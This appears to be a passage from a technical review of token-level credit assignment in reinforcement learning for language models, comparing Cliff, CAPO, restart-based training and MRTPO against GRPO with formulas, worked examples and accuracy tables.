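Suppose one 500-token solution is right and another goes wrong after 200 tokens. With μ at 0.5, A₊ is 1 and A₋ is −1. The average before the offset is (500 + 0 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.2, so the offset b is 0.2. The tokens of the right solution get 0.8, the 200 sound tokens of the wrong one get −0.2, and its last 300 get −1.2. Under GRPO, all 500 tokens of the wrong solution would get −1. Cliff doesn't separate sound tokens from faulty ones in the egg answer, because the first sentence is already faulty.

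A higher λ encourages the policy model to write many easy, correct steps before it attempts a hard one. With λ at 1, the average length grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, and maths accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Similarly, Cliff treats a solution that hits the length limit as wrong from the start, because a solution that never finished could otherwise count as correct throughout.

Cliff penalises everything after the first mistake, including a correct subtraction from a wrong number. Han and colleagues reason that steps built on a mistake provide little further information. But that is also a reason to ignore those steps, and ignoring them worked best for Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues on English–German translation. The Cliff experiments don't compare penalising later steps with ignoring them.

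The paper includes a good control for the position of the mistake, in which the same teacher judges only whether each solution is right. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with the strongest teacher model, which the paper doesn't name.

| Policy model and task | GRPO | Teacher judges whole solutions | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 61.68 | 62.37 | 65.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 24.20 | 24.83 | 25.96 |
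| Phi-4-mini, maths | 49.78 | 49.86 | 51.73 |
| Phi-4-mini, code | 21.72 | 24.94 | 24.93 |

Across the three teachers, knowing the position added between −0.01 and 3.4 points, with an average of 1.4. The gains were mostly larger in maths than in code.

The check on the teacher's own answer matters most for weaker teachers. Removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's maths score by 0.8 points with the strongest teacher, but with Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, it lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 50.9 to 48.3, below GRPO's score.

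A Cliff run of 200 steps, with 64 problems per step and 12 solutions per problem, produces 153,600 solutions. Judging them all at Fable 5.2's prices, including explanations and hidden reasoning, would cost about $16,700 if each solution had 500 tokens. The reference solutions would add $1,300. Cliff avoids part of this cost by skipping problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong, but many real solutions are longer than 500 tokens and would cost more to judge.

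### Penalties for faulty steps

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, had a large general-purpose model list every faulty step in a solution, without showing it a reference solution. The reward for a token is

R = Cr − Pf,

where r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and f is 1 if the token belongs to a faulty step and 0 otherwise. With C at 2 and P at 1, tokens in a right solution get 2, or 1 in a faulty step. Tokens in a wrong solution get 0, or −1 in a faulty step.

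C, the reward for a right final answer, has to be larger than P, the penalty for a faulty step, for every token of a right solution to score higher than every token of a wrong one. If both are 2, a faulty step in a right solution and a sound step in a wrong one both get 0. If P is 5 and C is still 2, the faulty step gets −3, so a wrong solution made of sound steps looks better than a right one with a faulty step. Xie and colleagues observed that too high a penalty led the policy model to write long strings of simple, correct steps while its final answers got worse.

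They tested four values of the penalty P with Qwen2.5-1.5B and C at 2. Averaged over three maths tests, accuracy was 29.3% with P at 0.1, 30.2% at 1, 29.5% at 2 and 26.2% at 5. The largest penalty clearly lowered accuracy, but penalising the labelled steps more heavily than the near-zero 0.1 added less than a percentage point at best.

The results look better in comparisons with GRPO, which uses the same judge on whole solutions. The table gives average accuracy over six or seven tests of maths and general reasoning.

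| Policy model | Judge scores whole solutions | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, best vote of four critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 15.5 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28.5 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 |

With one critique, two of the four models hardly improved. Using four critiques takes four times as much compute. The smaller models did best when a step counted as faulty only if all four critiques listed it, while the larger models did best when only half had to list it. The last column shows the better of these two rules for each model, so it slightly overstates CAPO's gains. About 40% of the 7B model's gain comes from AIME 2024, where it solved roughly two more of the 30 problems.

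### New attempts from the first mistake

A policy model can also use the position of a mistake to retry from that point. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions in separate steps. When a solution failed, the same model identified the first faulty step. A program then cut the solution off before that step and sampled four new continuations.

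Training compares these four continuations with one another, as GRPO does with whole solutions, and ignores the shared beginning. If two succeed and two fail, the difference must come from the text after the cut. The rest of the batch is four ordinary solutions from the original prompt. The method needs only a program that can check the results, not an outside labeller or reference solution.

Samanta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for choosing the restart point carefully. Suppose a better next step exists at only a share p of the points the model reaches. In the worst case they analyse, random restarts need 1/p² times as many samples as restarts at those points alone, or 100 times as many when p is 0.1. This is because restarts at the other points dilute the effect, as with He and Li's tokens.

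That result assumes perfect knowledge of the right restart points, which real models don't have. Claude Opus 4.5 checked OLMo-3-7B's restart points on coding problems and judged that about half came after the first mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the text before the restart point was sound, but in 16.3% when it contained the mistake.

Even so, OLMo learned two to three times faster with these restarts than with GRPO, while random restarts gave no advantage. Training and testing used the same 383 programming problems with different test cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether OLMo got better at programming in general.

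The results in other subjects are harder to interpret. After training on 400 olympiad maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 45.5% on physics questions with restarts from the located mistake, 39.8% with random restarts and 26.9% with GRPO. The standard deviations for the two restart methods were about 12 and 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On olympiad maths, the model scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% afterwards. Since its maths score didn't improve, the large gains in physics may partly reflect better handling of the question format.

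### Asking the verifier's information where to look

MRTPO, the method from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that compares the policy model's predictions with and without one reward's information in the prompt, needs neither a labeller nor new continuations. Let q be the distance between the two predictions at a token, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. The token's share of that reward's advantage is

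w = (1 − β) + βq / q̄,

where q̄ is the average distance over the response and β is 0.5. A token with average distance has a weight of 1, and one whose prediction doesn't change has 0.5.

The resulting weights are fairly mild. On database queries, 80% of the total distance falls on 26–29% of the tokens, which gives those tokens an average weight of about 1.9 and the others about 0.6. MRTPO therefore shifts credit towards the relevant tokens while still giving some to the rest.

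The method can also detect omissions. If an instruction requires quotation marks around the response and the model leaves them out, much of the distance falls on the first token, where the opening quotation mark should have been. When the model ends its response with a required phrase, that phrase receives about 40% of the distance, although it makes up 4% of the tokens.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separates the weights from their positions.

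| Version | Correct query results (%) |
|---|---|
| Same advantage for every token | 71.55 |
| MRTPO | 73.15 |
| One set of weights for all rewards together | 72.56 |
| MRTPO's weights in random positions | 71.03 |

Randomly shuffling the weights within each response removes the benefit, so the gain depends on which tokens receive which weights. The experiments with T-REG and DRLC lacked this control. The gain of 1.6 points is also large compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points).

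The extra readings of each response made training steps 10–20% longer. Faster learning offset part of this, since the 7B model passed the other method's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. The difference in learning speed was largest in a tool-calling task, where one reward depended only on a few formatting tags. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the correct format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and in 2% with equal advantages. The final accuracies were close, so in that task the token weights mainly saved training time.
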